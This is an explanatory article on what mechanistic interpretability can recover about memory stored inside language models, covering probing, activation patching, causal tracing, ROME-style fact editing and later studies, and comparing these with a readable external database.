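# What mechanistic interpretability can recover about memory inside language models, and how it compares with readable external memory

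## Where a language model keeps information and what it means to read it

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that studies the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how the network produces its outputs. Much of it concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots, which predict how a text continues. To predict text well, a model needs information such as facts about the world, rules of grammar, and the earlier parts of the text. It holds this information as numbers that nobody wrote by hand or labelled. Its developers can print every number and still not know which ones make the model answer "Paris" when a user asks for the capital of France.

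Ordinary software keeps its facts in databases and files that people can open, and engineers can connect a language model to such a store. We can then compare what researchers can recover from memory inside the network with what anyone can read in the external store.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector (a list of numbers). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the remaining steps in terms of a residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, the stream is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. This vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After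 the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads. Each head computes how much weight to give the current token and every earlier one, takes a weighted sum of the information at those positions, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. In "The capital of France is", this lets the position of "is" receive information from the position of "France". An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. Each MLP neuron in the layer responds to a pattern in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the strength of the response.

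A language model's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever text the model processes. Its activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs. The comparison also explains why it is hard to study either alone. A weight describes how one activation affects a later one, so its meaning depends on what those activations represent, just as the line "y = x + 5" means little to a reader who doesn't know what x and y are.

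The residual stream is hard to read. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless another layer removes it, which is why Elhage and colleagues compare the stream's dimensions to memory. They also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear this memory. Many neurons have to share these dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. The individual coordinates also have no meaning by themselves, because an engineer could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match, which would change every coordinate but leave the model's behavior the same.

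### One fact in three places

A language model given only the words "The capital of France is" continues with "Paris". The answer isn't in the text, so it has to come from the model's weights. Information stored in the weights is called parametric memory. It is the same for every user and lasts until someone retrains or edits the model.

Suppose instead that a story opens with France having moved its capital to Lyon, and a character later asks a taxi driver to take her to the capital. To continue the story correctly, the model needs information from the opening line. The activations carry that information and serve as the model's working memory. The weights do not change, so a new conversation starts without it.

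External memory sits outside the network. It could be a table with a row that pairs France with Paris. A program fetches the row when a question needs it and inserts it into the text the model reads. Anyone can open the table and correct the row.

These memories interact when the model runs. A fact in the weights affects an answer only through the activations it produces, and a row from the table usually has to enter the text, and so become working memory, before it can affect anything. The weights still influence the answer when a table is attached. If the row reads "Lyon", the model still has a strong learned tendency towards "Paris", and experiments are needed to find out which one prevails.

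### MLP layers as key-value memories

A natural place to look for parametric memory is the MLP layers, since they contain about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the formula for such a layer looks very much like the formula for a lookup:

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the vector that the layer receives at one position. Each row of the matrix K is a key, and the row of V with the same number is the value that belongs to it. One key with its value makes one MLP neuron. The function f is, in the simplest case, ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. (The formula leaves out bias terms, which shift the results by fixed amounts.)

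A layer with two neurons and a three-dimensional stream is enough to see it work. Let the input be (1, 0, 1). The layer multiplies it with each key, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products:

- key (1, 0, 1) scores 1×1 + 0×0 + 1×1 = 2
- key (0, 1, −1) scores 1×0 + 0×1 + 1×(−1) = −1, which ReLU cuts to 0

So the layer adds twice the first value vector and none of the second. If the first value is (0, 3, 0), the layer adds (0, 6, 0), which changes the stream from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 6, 1). An input of (1, 0, 0.2) would have scored 1.2 on the same key, so the layer would have added only 1.2 times the same value. Unlike database keys, which either match or don't, these keys can match to different degrees, and several can match at once.

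The formula doesn't show what a real network stores. To find out, Geva and colleagues studied a model trained on Wikipedia text, which had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each. They sampled 10 keys from each layer and, for each key, retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that scored highest on it. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys, and the patterns covered 65 to 80 per cent of the retrieved texts. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a text ending in "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers responded more often to topics, such as television shows. One lower-layer key responded to the word "press" whether it meant pushing a button or talking to journalists.

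The perfect score for 160 keys is weaker evidence than it seems, because only one student annotated each key and people are good at finding patterns in short lists. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of the field, cites work in which top-scoring examples suggested plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions in a network's activations.

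The values proved harder to read than the keys. Geva and colleagues converted each neuron's value into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether the top word was the one that came next in the text that scored highest on the neuron's key. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 upwards the rate rose to 3.5 per cent, which is far above the 0.0004 per cent expected from random guessing but still a small share of the values. A typical text also activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the top word of the layer's combined output differed from the top word of every neuron in it. Someone reading the neurons one at a time would therefore usually not find the layer's prediction in any of them.

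### Superposition

The trouble may be partly that neurons are the wrong unit, since many respond to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers therefore often work with features, which are directions in activation space that are each taken to represent one concept. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

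For example, a model can represent three features in two dimensions. Suppose each feature has an arrow of length 1 and the arrows are 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Multiplying any two arrows coordinate by coordinate and adding the products, as before, gives −0.5, so each feature partly counts against the other two. A later layer can read a feature by multiplying the activation by that feature's arrow in the same way and applying ReLU.

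| Active features | Activation | Scores for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, it is recovered exactly because ReLU removes the interference. When two are active, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, and no method of reading the state can distinguish it from one with no active features.

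The arrangement is worthwhile if such collisions are rare. When each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three coincide once in 8,000 cases. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn this kind of arrangement. The networks had to compress five artificial features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

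These were toy networks with made-up data, and the same researchers wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real ones. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a limit to the packing even in toy networks, a regime in which directions overlap and some features are still lost. Researchers still dispute the hypothesis, and Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether it is true of language models or only a useful way of thinking. Sparse autoencoders are nevertheless based on it. These are second networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

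### Information that is present and information that the model uses

The most direct way to look for information in a model's activations is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from them. A researcher runs a few thousand sentences through the model, saves the activations from one layer, labels each sentence (as past or present tense, say), and trains the classifier to predict the label from the activation. Good accuracy on new sentences suggests that the information is there, but the result needs a check because a flexible classifier can memorise its training examples. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a control in which researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's.

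A probe is a separate network trained after the original model, so its success doesn't show what the original model does with the information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) demonstrated this with models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the training sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still read tense from these models with about 80 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, and it did about equally well on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from word vectors that the models had inherited from earlier training. When the models started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 60 and 63 per cent. The models were older and simpler than transformers, but the argument doesn't depend on the architecture.

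To test use, researchers have to intervene. Ablation means switching a component off to see what the model can no longer do. The component may be a neuron, an attention head or a single direction, and for a direction the operation is

h′ = h − (h · w)w

where h is the activation and w a vector of length 1 along the direction. With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4): everything along w has gone and the rest is intact. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) turned this idea into a test, which removes a property from the activations and measures whether the model's predictions change.

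It is hard to confirm that an ablation has removed a property from a model. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports cases in which removing a probe's direction damaged the model's performance without erasing the information. The model may also encode the same information along other directions, so an ablation that leaves behaviour unchanged does not prove that the model ignores the information.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied two-layer transformers that had to close nested brackets in the correct order, a task where the right answer is known at every step. A probe could read the nesting depth, meaning the number of brackets still open, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the attention link from the closing bracket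 back to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by 1.4. Depth was therefore readable but not needed for accuracy, though the model did make some use of it. When the researchers intervened on the quantities that decide where attention goes, they found that the depth and distance directions take part in that computation.

In a full-sized language model the separation is less sharp. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truth from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, when the model had been told to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They ranked features from a sparse autoencoder by how closely each lined up with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.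 Ablating features from both lists flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, against 6 per cent for features that only the probe relied on and 1 per cent for random ones. When they ranked features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent. The probe was therefore a poor but not useless guide to which features affected the answers.

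Ablation is also blunt, because an activation carries many kinds of information at once. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see their effect, is more selective. A researcher runs "The capital of Italy is" and saves the activations, then runs "The capital of France is" and overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Sharkey and colleagues note that the experiment cannot detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

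A component can matter even if patching it leaves the output unchanged. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, says an unchanged output means the relevant information was somewhere else, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple counterexample. Suppose a model produces an answer only if components A and B both carry the right signal. Copying the right signal into A alone changes nothing, because B still has the wrong one. Breaking A in a run that works would show that A matters. If instead either component is enough, breaking A changes nothing, and restoring A in a run that fails shows its role. Real models do contain such backup components. When researchers disable certain attention heads, others take over part of the work, and one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite put the compensation at about 70 per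 cent of the lost effect.

Patching one place at a time can thus miss effects that depend on several places together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much it misses in idealised networks where the places combine through plain weighted sums. Single-site patching cannot detect 30 per cent of the dimensions of one family of possible interactions (cubic polynomials) with two places, and 71 per cent with five.

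### Five questions, and how a database answers them

Reading a memory can mean several things, and success at one does not guarantee success at another. It helps to ask five separate questions, first about a database table with one row per country and a column for its capital, because they have clear answers there.

| Question | The table of capitals | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone list the contents? | Yes. One query returns every row. | The table holds nothing except its rows. |
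| Can someone find a given item? | Yes. A search for "France" returns "Paris". | The searcher knows the spelling in use. |
| Can someone show that an item is absent? | Yes. If a search for "Atlantis" returns nothing, there is no such row. | The claim covers this table, not copies elsewhere. |
| Can someone change an item everywhere at once? | Yes. One update changes what every later query returns. | The fact sits in one row only. |
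| Does what someone reads drive behaviour? | Yes, for a program that prints the row it fetches. Edit the row and the printout changes. | No other source feeds the answer. |

Even a table falls short when people use it carelessly. The fourth answer no longer holds if a second table has its own copy of the capitals, and the fifth becomes doubtful if a language model is placed between the row and the user.

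Inside a network, all of these are open problems to some degree. Printing the weights gives a list of numbers but doesn't show what information they store. Showing that information is absent is probably the hardest. Belinkov recounts that early probing studies took a probe's failure as a sign that the information was missing, when a different probe might have found it. Changing a fact is difficult for a related reason, because an edit in one place leaves any other copy of the fact, or any other route to it, unchanged.

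Sharkey and colleagues hold that understanding a network requires knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal with it. Partial understanding, a lower standard, means answering some of the five questions, for some of the contents, with a measured error. The key-value study, for example, provides a partial list. It covers 160 of 65,536 neurons and leaves 20 to 35 per cent of each layer's top-scoring texts unexplained. Geva and colleagues did not switch any of those neurons off, so their experiment doesn't show whether the patterns they found drive the model's behaviour.

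## Changing one stored fact and then asking for it in other ways

Researchers can test whether the contents of an MLP layer drive what a model writes by changing them and seeing whether the answers change too. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did this with single facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They looked for the place where a model retrieves a fact, rewrote the weights there and questioned the edited model. They took most of their measurements on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their best-known edit, demonstrated on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Both models are small and old, and the dispute over what the edit proved mostly dates from 2022 to 2024. In 2026, researchers took up the same question with newer models.

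### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They ran the model three times on the same unfinished sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
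3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but overwrite one activation, at one layer and one token, with its clean value. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third measures how much the restored activation matters.

The researchers did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could recall correctly. The right answer's average probability was 27 per cent in the clean run and 8.5 per cent in the corrupted one. Restoring a single activation at layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of the lost 18.5 percentage points. At that token, the model has not yet processed the words after "Space Needle", so it seems to retrieve facts about a subject before processing the words that specify which one is needed.

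Most of this effect came from the MLP layers. Restoring the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. When the researchers restored an early activation but kept the later MLP outputs at that token corrupted, the early activation lost its effect. Keeping the attention outputs corrupted instead did not remove the effect.

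They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a representation of the subject and add what the model has learned about it, which attention then carries to the end of the sentence. But restoring the MLP output of only one layer had almost no effect, which suggested that a fact builds up over several layers. The pattern also had exceptions, such as "Windows Media Player", where the token that mattered for naming the manufacturer was "Windows" and not the last one.

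### Rewriting one matrix

The editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the second matrix of one MLP layer, W, which turns the activations of the layer's neurons into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME treats a fact as a pattern across the whole layer, whereas Geva and colleagues had treated each neuron as a separate memory with its own key. In ROME, the key k is the list of all the layer's neuron activations at one token, and the value is the layer's output, v = Wk.

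To move the Eiffel Tower, the researchers first need its key, k\*. They put 50 short random texts in front of the tower's name, run the model on each and average the neuron activations at the last token of the name. Then they need a new value, v\*. They search by gradient descent for a vector that makes the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Rome" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were, so that the tower remains a tower. Finally they replace W with

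W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Wk\* is the layer's current output for the Eiffel Tower, so v\* − Wk\* is the correction that output needs. The matrix C records how strongly each pair of neurons is active together, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. ᵀ turns a column into a row. Multiplying the column Λ by a row gives a matrix the same size as W, so the edit can change every number in W a little. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that W′k\* equals v\* exactly. Of all the matrices that satisfy this equation, W′ disturbs the layer's other stored associations least, measured by total squared error.

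A layer with two neurons shows what happens to other facts when one is edited. Let the output (1, 0) stand for Paris and (0, 1) for Rome. The Eiffel Tower has the key k\* = (1, 0) and the Louvre has k = (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1, so the cosine between them is 1×0.6 + 0×0.8 = 0.6. The layer outputs Paris for both, so changing the tower's output to Rome requires the correction (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1).

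Suppose first that C is the identity matrix. The formula becomes W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)k\*ᵀ, so the output for any key of length 1 changes by the correction, v\* − Wk\*, multiplied by the key's cosine to k\*. The tower's output receives the full correction and moves to (0, 1). The Louvre's output receives 0.6 of it and moves to (1, 0) + 0.6 × (−1, 1) = (0.4, 0.6), which is closer to Rome than to Paris.

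C is there to limit such damage. If the Louvre comes up often in text, its key has more weight in C. With C = I + 9kkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, the Louvre receives only 0.09 of the correction.

| Subject | Output before | After, C = identity | After, C = I + 9kkᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Louvre | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.91, 0.09) |

This protection makes the edit disturb rarer subjects more. A key of (0, 1), which is at right angles to the tower's, would have received none of the correction with the identity matrix but now receives −0.64 times the correction.

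To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 records, each with a false statement to write into a model, rephrasings of it, and questions about similar subjects whose answers should not change. They made 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, one at a time. ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one for practically all the statements and for 96.4 per cent of the rephrasings. For similar subjects, the true answer was still more probable than the false one in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before any edit. Ordinary finetuning of one layer did as well on the statements, but the true answer was more probable for only 40.4 per cent of the similar subjects.

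The Eiffel Tower edit also carried over to less direct questions. On their project page, Meng and colleagues show that the edited GPT-J answers as if the tower were in Rome when a prompt concerns travelling there from Berlin, and suggests places in Rome when asked what is nearby. They take this as evidence that the model has learned the new fact and isn't just repeating a sentence.

### Questions the edit does not reach

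All of these questions name the Eiffel Tower. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the edited model behaves as if unedited when a prompt leaves the name out. One such prompt led to text about the Colosseum, and when prompted about Paris, the model still placed the tower in that city. In another test, after an edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, the model answered English when the prompt contained her name and French when it identified her by a film she had appeared in.

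This follows from the formula, because the edit changes the layer's output for the key that the words "Eiffel Tower" produce, and a prompt about Rome or Paris produces other keys. In the same post, an edit to where "cheese" comes from had no effect on "fromage", the French word, though it sometimes changed the answer for cheddar or other cheeses. Changes seem to spread to subjects with similar keys, whether or not they follow logically from the edit.

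Changing one fact should also change the facts that follow from it. If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, it should also place the tower in Italy. Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). Their benchmark, RippleEdits, checks whether related facts change along with an edited one, and they found that prominent editing methods often fail to change them. The benchmark covers only a small share of the possible consequences, none more than two steps from the edited fact. Researchers are still looking for remedies, as *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) shows.

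Defenders of ROME have a fair answer to part of this criticism. Meng and colleagues wrote in 2022 that each edit works in only one direction, so changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change the reverse statement, which needs a second edit. They built ROME to study how models store facts, not as a practical way to update those facts. It is also unclear what a fully consistent edit would be. If the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome, someone still has to decide what "the famous tower in Paris" refers to and whether the people who built it worked in Italy. The same problem arises in a database with a separate column for the tower's country, but an engineer can look up which columns the database has, and nobody has such a list for GPT-J.

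### Locating a fact and choosing where to edit

Meng and colleagues also used the success of their edits as evidence that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. If it had, an edit should work best in the layers where the tracing effect for that fact is strongest. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For many of them, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that editing methods normally change.

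Edits did not work better at the layers where tracing had located the fact. ROME achieved 99 per cent of the largest possible improvement at layer 6 and over 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, edits worked slightly worse on the facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

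ROME succeeded almost everywhere, which left little variation for tracing to predict and could explain part of the result. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5 per cent on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

They still considered causal tracing useful for showing where information appears in the activations, which is a different question from where a change to the weights works best. Tracing had correctly indicated that the last token of the subject matters, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. They proposed that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, writing that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

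This is close to what Meng and colleagues had conjectured the year before, that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, we would expect edits to succeed in many layers, and a successful edit in one layer is little evidence that the model had stored the original fact there. Tracing shows reasonably well where retrieval happens on average, but not where a particular fact is stored.

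### Many edits in one model

Keeping a model up to date requires many edits, one after another. *But is it really in Rome?* reports that ROME can make about ten edits before the model gets worse. ROME's successor MEMIT, from Meng and colleagues, spreads each change over five or six layers and can make thousands of edits.

Some early failures were sudden. A few edits can make a model collapse, according to the subtitle of *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024). *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) discusses "disabling edits", single edits that destroy the model whenever they occur in a sequence of edits. Part of the cause was that ROME used two different types of key vector, according to *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025).

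Even without such edits, models get worse gradually. One reason, as the Louvre example shows, is that every edit also changes the output for other keys, and these changes add up. *O-Edit* (2024) cites an analysis according to which a sequence of edits loses nothing only if the edited facts are orthogonal, meaning that the cosine between their keys is 0. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found another reason in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*. A model's general abilities depend heavily on the few directions in each weight matrix along which the matrix stretches its input most, and repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions. Their method, REVIVE, protects them and preserved much of the models' general ability over as many as 20,000 edits. The number of edits has therefore become less of an obstacle, but a model that keeps its general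 abilities may still give the old answer when asked about an edited fact in another way.

### One fact in several question formats

*But is it really in Rome?* changed which entity the prompt names. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) kept the fact the same and changed the format of the question. A person who knows that Paris is the capital of France can use that fact to complete a sentence, answer an open question, choose from four options or confirm that a statement is true. A database would use the same row each time. Elhelo and colleagues tested in two ways whether a language model also has one store for all these formats.

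The researchers first followed OLMo-3-7B, an open model, through its training by examining 105 of the intermediate versions its developers publish. They used 230 facts of five kinds: the capital of a country, its official language, the country of a landmark, the city of a company's headquarters and the instrument a musician plays. They asked about each fact in six formats and noted when the model first answered reliably in each.

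Suppose the model can complete a sentence with "Paris" from step 90,000 of training and learns to answer multiple-choice questions in general at step 99,000. If both formats draw on one store, the model should be able to pick Paris from a list by step 99,000. In general, it should be able to give a fact in a format as soon as it has learned that format and can give the fact in another.

The researchers could test this prediction on 1,031 pairs of a fact and a format, and in 47.9 per cent of these the fact did not appear in time. For a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 50.3 per cent. Under stricter and looser definitions of a reliable answer, the figure ranged from 49 to 51 per cent for the smaller model and from 33 to 45 per cent for the larger.

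These percentages depend on when a model counts as having learned a format. Elhelo and colleagues required reliable answers on only a quarter of the facts. A fact the model already knew in another format counts as a failure if it is missing at that checkpoint, when the model may still be learning the new format. Some failures may therefore come from half-learned formats rather than separate stores. The opposite error is also possible, because a model could learn a fact separately for two formats at about the same time.

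A statistical test on the same model avoids the question of timing. If one store served all formats, the difficulty of the fact and the difficulty of the format should have separate effects that add up in the logarithm of the probability of a right answer. In the finished model, the fact explained 35 per cent of the variation and the format 3 per cent, but 23 per cent depended on the particular combination of the two. The remaining 39 per cent came from the wording of the prompt.

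### Removing a fact from one format only

The second experiment looked for the parts of a model that serve one fact in one format. For each such pair, Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask, a list with a 0 or a 1 for every MLP neuron and attention head, where 0 marks a component that belongs to the pair. They couldn't try every combination, so they gave each component an adjustable score, counted it as selected when the score fell below a threshold, and improved the scores over 2,500 training steps. Training minimised a sum of four penalties:

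L = L(necessary) + L(sufficient) + L(specific) + 10 × L(sparse)

The last term keeps the number of selected components small. The other three correspond to the criteria that the components have to meet, for example for the open question "What is the capital of France?":

- They are necessary if switching them off makes the model fail on the question.
- They are sufficient if they can bring back the answer. The researchers replace "France" with meaningless letters and insert the selected components' activations from a normal run, and the model should say "Paris" again.
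- They are specific if switching them off leaves everything else alone, both the same fact in other formats and other facts in the same format. Inserting their activations should not bring back any other answers either.

The researchers then tested each mask on wordings they had not used in training. They present official languages in OLMo-2-7B as a representative example. Switching off the components for a pair there reduced accuracy on that pair by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format changed by at most 8 per cent. Inserting the components' activations recovered between 69 and 102 per cent of the accuracy lost when the country's name was missing. Gemma-2-27B, the largest model for which they trained masks, showed the same pattern. Accuracy fell by 10 to 93 per cent on the targeted pairs and changed by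 at most 2 per cent elsewhere.

The masks for one fact could not share components, because the researchers excluded any component that an earlier mask had used. When they dropped this rule, the masks for two formats still shared only about 5 per cent of all the neurons found in either one. Random selections from the same layers would have shared 0.4 per cent, so the formats may share a small core of neurons.

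Elhelo and colleagues argue that this rules out a single store with a separate reading mechanism for each format. Damaging the store would affect the fact in every format, and damaging a reading mechanism would affect every fact in that format, but neither happened. The experiment shows that some components matter for one fact in one format. It is weaker evidence that nothing is shared, because training penalised the masks for including any component that was also needed for other formats. A shared store could exist alongside the components they found. The researchers acknowledge that their masks may not capture everything that contributes to an answer, and that they don't know how many other sets of components would meet the criteria.

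Formats in which the model has to produce the answer were also easier to isolate than formats in which it only has to recognise it, such as multiple choice. During training, facts the model could recognise often failed to carry over to other formats, while facts it could produce carried over more often. This is plausible, because recognising Paris among four cities takes less knowledge than naming it.

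### What reasoning brings back

The researchers then let the models reason in writing before answering. For landmarks and their countries in Gemma-2-9B, switching off a pair's components cut accuracy by 20 to 72 per cent when the model answered directly, but only by 12 to 30 per cent when it reasoned first. Reasoning also made the model more sensitive to switching off the components for other formats. The most harmful of these changes cut accuracy by at most 8 per cent without reasoning and by 11 to 31 per cent with it. This suggests that a model that reasons in writing also uses what it has stored for other formats.

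Anyone who changes a fact should therefore test the change in several formats, with and without reasoning. Attempts to remove hazardous knowledge need the same tests, because an answer that returns in another format could do harm.

How far the findings extend is unclear. They cover five relations, in English, and the experiments with masks used only facts that a model already recalled well in every format. For many combinations of model and relation, that left between 17 and 40 facts. Lesser-known facts may behave differently, and so may knowledge that does not fit the pattern of subject, relation and object, such as how to carry out a procedure or why an event happened. Finding the masks for a single fact took about five hours on a graphics processor, so widening the study would take a lot of computing time, and the method is too slow to list everything a model knows.

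### Several routes through the layers

Even within one format, a model can retrieve a fact in more than one way. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) traced which layers have to process a subject before the model can answer, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts each for LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the models complete with "German". The researchers took the activations for "Angela Merkel" at one layer and copied them into all later layers, so that the name received no further processing. They started at the lowest layer and moved up until the model could still answer "German" under this change. On average, this happened at about layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

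Next they checked which layers up to that point were necessary. They passed the name's activations directly from one layer to a later one and filled the layers in between with activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers. At least one layer was unnecessary for 33 per cent of the facts in LLaMA and 79 per cent in Qwen. So Qwen usually retrieves a fact through non-adjacent layers, while LLaMA usually uses an unbroken run of early layers.

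When the researchers let the search continue into deeper layers, they found a second route for 80 per cent of the facts in LLaMA and 83 per cent in Qwen. These routes were longer and ended around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of the prompts, the first part of one route also worked with the last part of the other.

Hochman and colleagues think this may explain the puzzle Hase and colleagues found. If a subject has to pass through several layers before the answer is available, an edit can succeed at any necessary step, wherever the fact is stored. Their search did not try every combination of layers, so there may be more routes than they found. They also don't know whether a model ever uses the second route when nobody interferes with it. The second route's depth also depended on the method. When they stopped inserting activations from the sentence about Bill Gates, the second routes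 ended about three or four layers later.

### Facts that a model memorises but does not use

Finetuning is the more common way to add facts to a model, and a finetuned model can also state a fact but fail to use it. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) finetuned six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on facts from a biomedical and an academic database. Before training, the models could answer at most about 6 per cent of the questions. One fact was that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos, and another was that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. After training, the researchers asked which drug targets the proteins expressed in embryos, a question that requires both facts.

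The models recalled at least 97 per cent of the individual facts. But they correctly answered only 8 to 18 per cent of the biomedical questions that combined two of those facts, and 5 to 8 per cent of the academic ones.

The model sometimes had the necessary information even when the step was missing. Dai and colleagues copied the activations for the entity named in the question from one layer to another within the same model, which adds nothing that the model had not computed itself. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on the biomedical questions rose to between 32 and 54 per cent. Copying from early or late layers into the middle ones worked best. The researchers concluded that finetuning often stores a fact in layers where the computation that combines facts cannot use it.

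The gain is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the layers by checking which ones led to the right answer. Copying activations from an unrelated fact also helped, though much less. In the smallest Qwen model, these unrelated activations raised accuracy from 8 to 15 per cent, while the right activations raised it to 44 per cent.

To see whether training could make the same correction, the researchers added a term to finetuning that pulls a middle layer's activations for the entity towards those of a later layer. This nearly doubled accuracy on the combined questions in two Qwen models and raised it by about a fifth in two LLaMA models, without making the models forget the individual facts. Accuracy started low, however, and the models still failed on many questions whose component facts they could state correctly.

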